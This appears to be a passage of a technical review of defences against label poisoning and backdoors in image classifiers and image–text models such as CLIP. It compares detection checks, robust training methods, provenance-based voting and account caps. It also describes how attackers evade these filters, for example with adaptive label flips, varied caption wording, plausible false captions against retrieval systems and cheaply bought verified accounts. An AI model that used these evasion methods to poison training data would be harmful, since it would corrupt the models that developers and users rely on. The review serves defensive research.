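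Dey and Islam tested both checks against FLIP, the backdoor that changes only labels. They used CIFAR-10 with 1,500 of its 50,000 training labels flipped. For each check, they deleted the pictures it scored as most suspicious, retrained the model and measured how often the striped trigger still worked.

They found that the choice of features matters more than the choice of check. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a flipped label is scored as more suspicious than a correct one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In an attack that made a model classify striped dogs as cats, the neighbour check scored 0.546 with features from the poisoned model and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public network trained without labels.

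The check does badly with the poisoned model's features because training has already moved the mislabelled dogs towards the cats, so their labels match those of their neighbours. To confirm this, Dey and Islam trained the same kind of network on clean labels, and the check scored 0.995 with that network's features. A defender couldn't use that network, because training it requires clean labels, and anyone who has those doesn't need the check.

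They also compared the prototype check with SPECTRE, the defence that FLIP's inventors recommend. SPECTRE uses the poisoned model's features to estimate what is normal for each class, with statistics that a few outliers can't easily distort, and deletes the pictures that deviate most. The prototype check used DINOv2 features and left the most unusual fifth of each class out of its average.

| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Attack success |
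|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype check | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype check | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, while the prototype check deleted about 6% of the data and gave better results. To catch 90% of the flipped labels in the truck attack, SPECTRE had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled pictures, while the prototype check had to delete only 69. SPECTRE is much more efficient when it is given the attacker's target class, but a real defender wouldn't know which class that is.

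The prototype check is also faster than SPECTRE. Including the final retraining, it took 8% longer than training the model once. SPECTRE took twice as long as training once, because it needs a model trained on the poisoned data before it can start.

On the harder pairs of classes, the attack's success rate was still 24.6% for cars classified as trucks and 24.4% for cats classified as dogs, close to the rate for dogs classified as cats. Some of these errors are not due to the attack, since a model trained on clean labels also classified 6.1% of the striped dogs as cats.

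To explain the difference between pairs, Dey and Islam counted the pictures that could take the wrong label and still agree with at least half of their neighbours. No trucks met this test when labelled as deer, but 265 dogs did when labelled as cats. The count did not predict how much of the attack would survive, because the other two pairs had counts of only 72 and 82. Only one of the four pairs had a count of zero, so there is little evidence that such pairs are safe. If the pattern holds for clothes, an attacker could get more false labels past the defence with vests and dresses than with shawls and underwear.

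### Why better detection can leave a worse model

A check with a better detection score doesn't always protect the model better. Dey and Islam also tried Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, on the dog attack. Its AUROC was 0.959, slightly higher than the prototype check's 0.951. But when each method deleted 2,728 pictures, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning, compared with 25.7% with the prototype check.

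This is because AUROC averages over the whole list of pictures, while a developer deletes only the top of it. With an AUROC of 0.959, a flipped label ranks on average below about 2,000 of the 48,500 correct labels, and with 0.951 below about 2,400. Both averages are close to the cut-off of 2,728, so they are a poor guide to how many flipped labels fall above it. The prototype check put far more of them near the top.

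Dey and Islam then gave the attacker full knowledge of the check, so that the attacker flipped only labels that the check would rate as unsuspicious. The prototype check detected 1.4% of the flips designed to evade it, while the simpler neighbour check detected 58.5% of the same flips. The neighbour check was also harder to evade. Under the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could place only five flips against it, compared with 579 against the prototype check.

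Switching to the other check did not stop the attack, however. When the developer deleted 5% of the data, the neighbour check caught 45.0% of the flips aimed at the prototype check, and the prototype check caught 28.4%. After retraining, attack success was 22.2% with the neighbour check and 24.2% with the prototype check, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with three runs each. Deletion lowered attack success by only four or five percentage points, whichever check the attacker targeted.

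This evasion made the attack much weaker. Its success rate after deletion was about 14% to 24%, compared with 95% for the original attack on an undefended model. A more capable attacker might do better, because this one chose which labels to flip but did not redesign the rest of the attack to suit the restriction.

### How the checks would treat Clothing1M

CIFAR-10 is an easy dataset for these checks. Its labels were clean before the attack, and DINOv2 separates its classes so well that a picture's nearest neighbours predict its class correctly 96.3% of the time. Clothing1M has many more accidental label errors, and its classes look more alike.

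The table uses the published error rates to estimate roughly what the neighbour check would do there, assuming that all of a picture's neighbours show the same kind of garment and have the usual mix of labels for that garment.

| Picture | Label | Expected neighbour score | Result with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shawl | Shawl | 0.08 | Kept |
| Shawl | Underwear | At least 0.92 | Deleted |
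| Vest | Vest | 0.54 | Usually deleted |
| Vest | Dress | 0.73 | Deleted |
| Sweater | Sweater | 0.89 | Deleted |
| Sweater | Knitwear | 0.38 | Usually kept |

The check works well for shawls, but it would delete most correctly labelled sweaters and keep many mislabelled ones. A higher cut-off would not cleanly separate correctly labelled vests from mislabelled ones either. With 20 neighbours, chance typically moves a score by about 0.1, so the two groups' scores would overlap.

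Lee and colleagues tested a simple prototype, the average of each class, on Clothing1M. It misjudged whether a label was right 30.6% of the time, a modest improvement on accepting every label, which would have been wrong 38.5% of the time. CleanNet, which had learned from checked labels, was wrong 15.9% of the time. For a dataset this noisy, even a small clean subset seems to help much more than a clever check without one.

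### Training against simulated label attacks

In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) tried to make the classifier itself less sensitive to false labels. Their method, FLORAL, trains a support vector machine in rounds. In each round, a simulated attacker finds the training examples that most influence the boundary between the classes and flips the labels of a random subset. FLORAL then adjusts the boundary to account for the altered labels.

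FLORAL was tested on artificial points in two dimensions, film reviews from IMDB and handwritten digits from MNIST. With 25% of the labels flipped on the artificial data, FLORAL reached 76.8% accuracy and an ordinary support vector machine reached 71.7%. With 40% flipped on the film reviews, FLORAL reached 86.4%, compared with 77.2% for RoBERTa, a language model trained on the same labels. But an ordinary support vector machine using features from RoBERTa reached 85.8%, so most of FLORAL's advantage over RoBERTa did not come from its simulated attacks.

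With 10% of the review labels flipped, FLORAL and the ordinary machine were equally accurate. Someone posting false tags would usually control far less than 10% of a large dataset and target one kind of picture. These tests used no pictures from the web and measured only overall accuracy, so they give little reason to expect FLORAL to stop such an attack.

### Filters for pictures and captions

A similarity filter tests captions much as the prototype check tests labels. An already trained model such as CLIP embeds each picture and its caption, and the filter discards the pair if the two embeddings are too far apart.

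This simple filter does well against plain false captions. In a comparison of defences by Li and colleagues, who developed the TraceGuard filter, the simple filter removed every false pair in an attack on chosen pictures. It also removed 99.7% of false pairs in Yang and colleagues' attack, which attaches captions to the wrong class of picture. In each case it discarded a little under 5% of the clean pairs.

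Filters that compare each caption with its image fail when the two seem to belong together. Such a filter found none of the poisoned pairs in Shadowcast, an attack built from plausible pairs, and only 26% of those in a backdoor attack called BadCLIP++. When Li and colleagues trained models after filtering out poorly matched or unusual pairs, BadCLIP++ still worked more than 87% of the time.

TraceGuard looks at how each pair relates to the rest of the dataset. One of its six measurements resembles the neighbour check, with captions in place of labels. It finds the $k$ pictures most similar to picture $i$ and averages how similar their captions are to caption $i$:

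$$S(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_k(i)}\langle e(y_i),e(y_j)\rangle,$$

where $e(y)$ is the embedding of caption $y$ and the angle brackets measure similarity. If a photograph of an aeroplane has a caption about sheep, its neighbours are mostly other aeroplanes with captions about aeroplanes, so $S(i)$ is low.

Other measurements detect phrases that recur across the dataset, or test whether a caption fits its image better with one phrase removed. These could help when there are enough false pairs to be each other's neighbours. TraceGuard ranks every pair in several ways and removes those near the top of several rankings. It also sets how many pairs to remove, since the developer doesn't know the poisoning rate.

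Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. After a model was trained on the filtered data, the attack worked at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 cases. The model's accuracy on its ordinary task fell by 0.5 percentage points in the test with Yang and colleagues' attack, but by 14 points in a test with an attack called MP-Nav.

Some of TraceGuard's failures matter for false descriptions. It let through enough ToxicTextCLIP captions for that attack to succeed, and it missed BadCLIP++ completely at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%. A false tagger's share of a large crawl would be far smaller than 5%. An attacker who knew how TraceGuard worked could also evade it by varying the wording. In one test, using two alternative phrases reduced the share of poisoned pairs it found from 100% to 13% and raised attack success after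 filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

TraceGuard also deletes data from clean datasets. It removed 5% to 10% of each dataset that came from a single source and 20% of one from mixed sources, which more closely resembles a crawl of the open web.

### Training that relies less on the original captions

Other defences leave the data in place and change how an image–text model learns from it. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* introduced RoCLIP, which keeps a changing pool of captions from other pairs. During training, it regularly replaces a picture's own caption with the caption in the pool that is most similar to the picture. If an attacker has given a photograph of a cat a caption about basketball, RoCLIP will probably replace that caption with one about another cat, which breaks the link between the photograph and basketball.

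SafeCLIP, the method in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), first trains on pictures and captions separately, so that a false caption can't affect what the model learns from the pictures. After a short, cautious period of ordinary image–text training, it sorts the pairs by how well picture and caption match. It then uses only the well-matched pairs for image–text training, and continues to train on the pictures and captions from the other pairs separately.

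OTCCLIP replaces captions as RoCLIP does, but compares pictures and captions in more detail. It divides a picture into patches and a caption into words or parts of words, then looks for the cheapest way to match one set with the other. If $S_{uv}$ is the similarity between patch $u$ and word $v$, and $T_{uv}$ is how much of the patch the method assigns to that word, the cost is

$$\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,(1-S_{uv}),$$

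with an extra term that makes the calculation faster. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, because it has the same form as finding the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses to several shops. The picture gets the caption with the lowest cost in a pool of 10,000.

*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* compares the three methods on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. The table also includes results from Yao and colleagues, who attacked two of the methods with ToxicTextCLIP.

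| Training method | Success against chosen pictures | Success of a patch backdoor | Success of ToxicTextCLIP | Average accuracy on ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 93.75% | 93.25% | 95.83% | 10.35% |
| RoCLIP | 56.25% | 11.72% | 70.83% | 9.29% |
| SafeCLIP | 6.25% | 0% | 64.17% | 11.75% |
| OTCCLIP | 0% | 0% | Not tested | 13.11% |

The last column shows accuracy on the ten datasets without any further training. It is low for every method because a million pairs is very little data for CLIP. RoCLIP was about one percentage point less accurate than ordinary training, while the other two methods were more accurate. OTCCLIP's main drawback is the extra computation needed to match patches with words, which could become a serious problem with hundreds of millions of pairs.

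The differences between the best methods are less certain than they look. Every success rate against chosen pictures is a multiple of 1/16, which suggests that the test used 16 pictures. SafeCLIP's 6.25% and OTCCLIP's 0% would then differ by only one picture.

Defences also tend to perform better in their inventors' own tests. "Better Safe than Sorry" reports that SafeCLIP cut the success rate of attacks on chosen pictures from 93.75% to 0%. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that RoCLIP cut the success rate of three kinds of backdoor to nearly 0% in a test with 100,000 pairs, but in the OTCCLIP comparison, backdoors still worked between 5% and 26% of the time. Li and colleagues also found a far larger loss of accuracy. Against Yang and colleagues' attack, RoCLIP reduced attack success about as much as TraceGuard did,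 but it lowered performance on the ordinary task by 59 percentage points.

ToxicTextCLIP shows how much these defences depend on the wording of the false captions. SafeCLIP stopped nearly every attack that used simple captions, but almost two thirds of the attacks with more carefully written captions succeeded. The older method of Yang and colleagues, tested alongside ToxicTextCLIP, succeeded 25% of the time.

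### False text that fits its picture

Filters that compare text with pictures rely on false text fitting worse than true text. Edemacu and Shokri (2026) showed in *Hidden in the Metadata* that false text doesn't always fit worse. They attacked a retrieval system, which answers questions by looking up pictures and captions in a database, so no model was trained on the false text.

The attack leaves each picture unchanged and gives it a new caption that contains a false claim. A language model writes several candidates. The attack discards any that fit the picture too poorly, then picks the one closest to the question it wants the system to answer wrongly. If $e(t)$, $e(q)$ and $e(x)$ are the embeddings of the caption, the question and the picture, it looks for the caption that

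$$\text{maximises }\langle e(q),e(t)\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle e(x),e(t)\rangle\ge\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable similarity to the picture.

Edemacu and Shokri then used four image–text models to measure how well true and false captions matched their pictures. The two sets of scores overlapped so much that no cut-off would remove most of the false captions while keeping most of the true ones. On one set of questions, the system repeated the attacker's claim between 37% and 92% of the time, depending on the models it used.

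A caption can score well if it describes the objects in a picture accurately and gets only one detail wrong, because that detail has little effect on the overall similarity. An attacker who wants a vest to pass as a dress has to mislabel the main object, which should be harder to hide.

Clothing1M's keyword rule makes it easier for a false label to get past a similarity filter. The invented listing "Gilet, lovely over a dress" describes a photograph of a vest fairly well, so it might pass the filter, yet the rule could still label the picture "dress". A developer could prevent this by comparing the picture with the final label instead of the seller's text. For a vest labelled "dress", the filter would then check the picture against the phrase "a photo of a dress", to which the attacker couldn't add accurate details.

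## Defences that use who supplied the label

Checks that compare a label with its picture are less reliable when the wrong label is plausible. In Clothing1M, a vest labelled "dress" looks ordinary because sellers' text gives 27% of vests that label. But a developer who knows which seller wrote each description can judge all of that seller's labels together. If honest sellers made this mistake independently on each picture, the chance that a given honest seller would label ten out of ten vests "dress" would be about two in a million.

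Real sellers are less random than that. Xiao and colleagues suspected that each seller has naming habits, so an honest seller might call every vest a dress. A seller whose labels are consistently wrong is a poor source of training data, whatever the motive.

Keeping the sources separate can also allow a stronger guarantee on a learning method's error rate. An older result shows that if an attacker can corrupt a share $\alpha$ of a single dataset, no method can guarantee an error rate below $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, however much data it has. For $\alpha$ = 10%, that limit is about 11%. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) discusses this result and proves that the limit disappears if the data comes in separate batches, fewer than half of the batches are corrupt, and each batch is large enough. Merging the batches before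 training loses the guarantee, even with a robust training method.

### A model of every labeler

A picture on the web usually has only one labeler, so Dawson and Polikar predict how each of the other labelers would have labelled it. Their defence has three stages:

1. Train a separate model to imitate each labeler. It learns from that labeler's pictures and labels, and from all the other pictures without their labels. This is called semi-supervised learning.
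2. Ask every model to label every picture, then combine the answers with the labels that people really supplied to get one label per picture.
3. Train the final classifier on the combined labels with a noisy-label method, because some honest mistakes remain.

The models in the first stage don't need to be accurate. A model that imitates a dishonest labeler well gives wrong answers, and Dawson and Polikar don't try to correct it at that stage.

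Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each label 100 photographs of cats, dogs and rabbits honestly, with a few mistakes. Dan labels 600 but swaps the labels for cats and dogs. If a third of each person's photographs show cats, the merged dataset has 200 cats labelled "dog" and about 100 labelled "cat", so an ordinary classifier would probably learn Dan's swapped labels. If the defence models each labeller separately, Dan has only one vote in four. In each row of the table, one answer is the label the person supplied and the other three come from models.

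| Photograph | Labelled by | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan | Most votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | Ann | Cat | Cat | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Clear dog | Ben | Dog | Dog | Dog | Cat | Dog |
| Blurred cat | Cara | Cat | Cat | Rabbit | Dog | Cat |
| Clear cat | Dan | Cat | Cat | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Blurred dog | Dan | Dog | Cat | Dog | Cat | Tie |

The vote corrects Dan's label on the clear cat and Cara's honest mistake on the blurred one. To break the tie, the developer can give more weight to labelers who usually agree with the others. If each labeler's weight is their number of agreements in the table, Ann gets 8, Ben 8, Cara 7 and Dan 1, so "dog" wins by 15 to 9. Dawson and Polikar combined the answers with their own method, OpinionRank, which doesn't assume any particular pattern of errors.

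### How well it worked

Under data flooding, the full defence stayed accurate on both MNIST and SVHN, even when one adversary supplied about 84% of the labels. When Dawson and Polikar left out the third stage, which uses DivideMix, the defence still resisted the adversary but suffered from honest labelers' mistakes. DivideMix on its own failed against the adversary.

A defence that counts labelers instead of labels easily handles flooding from a single account. On MNIST, the adversary supplied 49,000 labels but got one vote, against nine for the honest labelers. If it had split those labels among 49 accounts, each account would have supplied 1,000 labels, as many as each honest labeler, and the adversary would have had 49 votes against nine.

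The test with multiple adversaries comes closer to this. The defence withstood a larger share of dishonest labelers than the other methods did, but it too failed when that share became extreme. Voting can't be expected to do much better, because dishonest labelers look like the reliable group once they are in the majority and agree with each other.

The defence also needs a lot of computing power. Dawson and Polikar acknowledge this but give no running times. They trained ten imitation models for MNIST and five for SVHN, and point out that developers can train such models in parallel.

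A crawl would need far more models, each trained on far less data. Li, Snoek and Worring (2009), in *Learning Social Tag Relevance by Neighbor Voting*, collected 3.5 million Flickr photographs from 272,368 accounts, an average of about 13 per account. Imitating every account would take 272,368 models, and for each to label every photograph would take about 950 billion predictions. Thirteen photographs are far too few to show how someone would label thousands of other subjects. The honest labelers in the flooding tests each supplied at least 1,000 labels, for only ten classes.

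Dawson and Polikar also assume that every labeler sees a random sample of the same kinds of picture, but a bird photographer and a shoe shop label different kinds. The defence might work better for a few large sellers with overlapping stock than for Flickr.

Clothing1M and WebVision can't settle the question because neither identifies the labelers. For WebVision, Li and colleagues saved location and camera details for some Flickr photographs along with the text, but don't mention the uploader. According to Dawson and Polikar, even the record of which paid worker checked which validation picture is lost.

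### Tag spam and agreement between users

Researchers were studying dishonest taggers well before false tags became a concern for image classifiers. In *Combating Spam in Tagging Systems* (2007), Koutrika, Effendi and colleagues simulated a site with 10,000 documents (which could be photographs), 500 possible tags and 1,000 users, who each attached ten tags. By default, 10% of the users were malicious and always chose wrong tags.

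They proposed trusting users whose tags match other people's. A user's coincidence factor is

$$c(u)=\sum_{(d,t)}\text{number of times other users put tag }t\text{ on document }d,$$

where the sum covers every tag $t$ that user $u$ put on a document $d$. A search for a tag then ranks each document by the total coincidence factor of the users who gave it that tag.

In their example, users 1 and 2 falsely put tag $a$ on one document, and user 3 correctly puts it on another. A search that counts tags would favour the falsely tagged document by two to one. But users 1 and 2 agree only with each other, so each has a factor of 1, while user 3 agrees three times with other users about other tags and so has a factor of 3. The correctly tagged document therefore scores 3, and the falsely tagged one scores 2.

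In the simulation, this ranking roughly halved the spam in search results compared with counting tags, as long as the malicious users acted independently. It backfired when they colluded, because if 100 accounts put the same false tag on the same document, each account gains 99 points of apparent reliability, which also promotes its other false tags.

Koutrika and colleagues also simulated a moderator who checks 5% of the documents and, on finding one wrong tag, deletes everything posted by the user who added it. This cut spam by almost half in searches that return matching documents in random order. It helped more when each user posted more tags.

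A moderator like this would work well against a mass uploader. If one account posts 100 falsely tagged photographs and the moderator checks a random 5% of all photographs, there is a 99.4% chance of finding at least one, and all 100 are then deleted. But the rule is too harsh for real tags. About a third of WebVision's labels are wrong, so an honest uploader with ten photographs would have a 16% chance of losing them all. A developer would have to delete only accounts with many more errors than usual.

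The coincidence factor is harder to adapt because it needs several people to tag the same item. If only the uploader tags each photograph, every user's factor is zero. The obvious substitute is to compare the tags on photographs that look alike.

### One vote per uploader

Li, Snoek and Worring did this with a method that resembles the neighbour check. To decide whether tag $w$ suits a photograph, it finds the $k$ most similar photographs and calculates

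$$n_w-k\,\frac{|L_w|}{|\Phi|},$$

where $n_w$ is the number of neighbours with the tag, $|L_w|$ is the number of photographs with it in the whole collection, and $|\Phi|$ is the size of the collection. The second term is the number of matches to expect by chance, so a tag such as "2007" doesn't score well just because it is common.

One defence allows each user at most one photograph among the neighbours that vote on a tag, so that one person's near-identical photographs can't dominate. For one photograph tagged "tiger", this limit reduced the tag's score from 557 to 6, with 1,000 neighbours voting in each case. The score fell because a few users had supplied most of the support. The tag could still be correct, since someone who takes hundreds of photographs at a zoo may tag them all correctly.

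The same rule would weaken a mass upload. Suppose 100 honest sellers each post two correctly labelled pictures of a certain style of vest, and an attacker posts 300 pictures of the same style labelled "dress". The table applies if all of these pictures are counted in the vote.

| Attacker's accounts | How votes count | Votes for "dress" | Votes for "vest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One per picture | 300 | 200 |
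| 1 | One per account | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | One per account | 50 | 100 |
| 150 | One per account | 150 | 100 |

With 150 accounts, the attacker has 60% of the votes, the same share as when every picture counted.

Li, Snoek and Worring tested their method on 20 search terms, with 1,000 hand-checked photographs for each. On average, the tags were right for only 52% of the photographs, and the tag "tiger" was right for 22%, although the researchers counted toys, paintings and statues as wrong. Ranking search results by the new scores instead of the original tags raised average precision by 24%. This is good evidence that neighbour voting helps with honest errors. But the experiment included no attackers and didn't measure how much of the gain came from giving each user one vote.

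### Caps and fake accounts

A developer can also limit how many pictures each account contributes. With a cap of two, an attacker who wants to place 100 false pictures needs 50 accounts instead of one. But Koutrika and colleagues noted in 2007 that one person may use several usernames, and there is now a large market in fake accounts.

Most platforms ask new users to confirm a code sent to a phone, and vendors sell these confirmations. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes an index that tracks the price of a confirmation for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives worldwide averages of $0.08 for Shopify, $0.10 for Instagram and $0.12 for Amazon. Prices also vary by country, from an average of $0.10 in the UK to $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules.

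Some purchases fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. The table applies these figures to the attacks in the earlier examples, assuming a cap of two pictures per account.

| False pictures | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.10 each | Cost at $0.10 if 21% work | Cost at $4.93 each |
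|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | $5 | $24 | $247 |
| 300 | 150 | $15 | $71 | $740 |
| 722 | 361 | $36 | $172 | $1,780 |

These prices cover only phone verification, not the work of running the accounts or the risk that the site will close them. Some shops may also require more from a seller than a phone number. Still, where verification costs ten cents, the cap adds more inconvenience than expense.

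Capping the number of pictures accepted from each account can also increase an attacker's share of the data. A cap of two would keep at most 545,000, or 16%, of the 3.5 million photographs that Li, Snoek and Worring collected. If an attacker had added 100 pictures from 50 accounts, two from each, all of them would survive, and their share of the data would rise more than sixfold. A separate cap for each class, or for each group of similar pictures, would discard fewer honest photographs.

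A strict cap also hides the pattern that gives a dishonest account away. Two vests out of two labelled "dress" would be unremarkable, because about 7% of honest sellers would do the same by chance. Konstantinov and colleagues express the problem more generally. If $k$ honest sources and some corrupt ones supply $m$ examples each, and the corrupt ones make up a share $\alpha$ of the total, their method's error exceeds the best possible by at most roughly

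$$2\,s(km)+6\alpha\,s(m),$$

where $s(n)$ is how far an error rate measured on $n$ examples may be from the true one. It shrinks as $n$ grows. If the corrupt share stays the same, adding more accounts reduces the first term, but only more examples per account reduce the second. With two pictures per account, an attacker who keeps the same share of the accounts therefore keeps the second term large, however many accounts there are. Developers would do better to judge each account on everything it has posted, and apply the cap only when choosing pictures for training.

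Moderation also loses most of its effect if an attacker can easily open many accounts. If a moderator checks 5% of all photographs, an account with two false ones has about a 10% chance of being caught. Out of 50 such accounts, the moderator would remove about five, leaving about 90 of the 100 false photographs in place.

The developer would then have to work out which accounts belong together. Koutrika and colleagues suggest that a moderator look first at users who agree with others unusually often, since collusion produces that pattern. Accounts that appeared in the same week and gave the same rare label to similar pictures would also be worth checking. If the developer treats such a group as one source, the group gets one vote again. But honest users can look like such a group too, for example when members of a club photograph the same rare bird on the same day. Ignoring accounts that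 were new at the time of the crawl would be simpler, but an attacker could get around this by creating accounts early enough.

### What a dataset would have to record

None of these defences works unless the dataset keeps some record of where each label came from.

| Record | What a developer could do with it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader or seller | Judge an account's labels together, cap them or give them one vote | Links all of a person's pictures |
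| Site | Spot a site whose text is often wrong | Says little on Flickr, where all accounts share one site |
| Time of upload | Find sudden bursts of similar labels | Can reveal a person's habits |
| Age of the account | Give less weight to new accounts | Penalises honest newcomers |

At least one large dataset, Yahoo's *YFCC100M*, records who uploaded each item. It lists 100 million photographs and videos from Flickr, and gives the uploader's user ID and nickname, the dates when each item was taken and uploaded, and the address of the item's Flickr page. Some entries also have coordinates, which can be accurate to the street.

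Together, such details could show where a named person was on a given day. Yahoo forbids users to infer personal information beyond what the dataset already contains, but that rule depends on people obeying it. A safer design would replace each account name with a random code and leave out the exact location. The code would be enough for counting votes and applying caps, but it would not protect anyone if the dataset also linked to the original page.

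Provenance, a record of where data came from and what happened to it, has other uses in security. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, proposed using it to defend against poisoning. *UTrace* (2024) is part of a line of research that traces an attack from the poisoned model back to its source. If a classifier began to call one style of vest a dress, a similar method might identify the listings responsible, and a seller's ID would then lead to that seller's other listings.

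Stokes and England (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, use cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with the training data, the software or the finished model. Like the hashes that protect against swapped pictures, these checks don't show whether a tag was true when it was written, but a valid signature makes it harder for the tagger to deny having written it.

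In 2021, Dawson and Polikar urged dataset builders to record who supplied each label. It is unclear how many of the image datasets released in 2025 and 2026 do so. The web addresses in a list such as CommonPool may identify the site but often don't identify the account. Researchers could already use YFCC100M to test the defence of counting one vote per uploader. They could add false tags to a private copy, divide the tags among different numbers of invented accounts, and measure how many accounts it takes before the defence stops helping.
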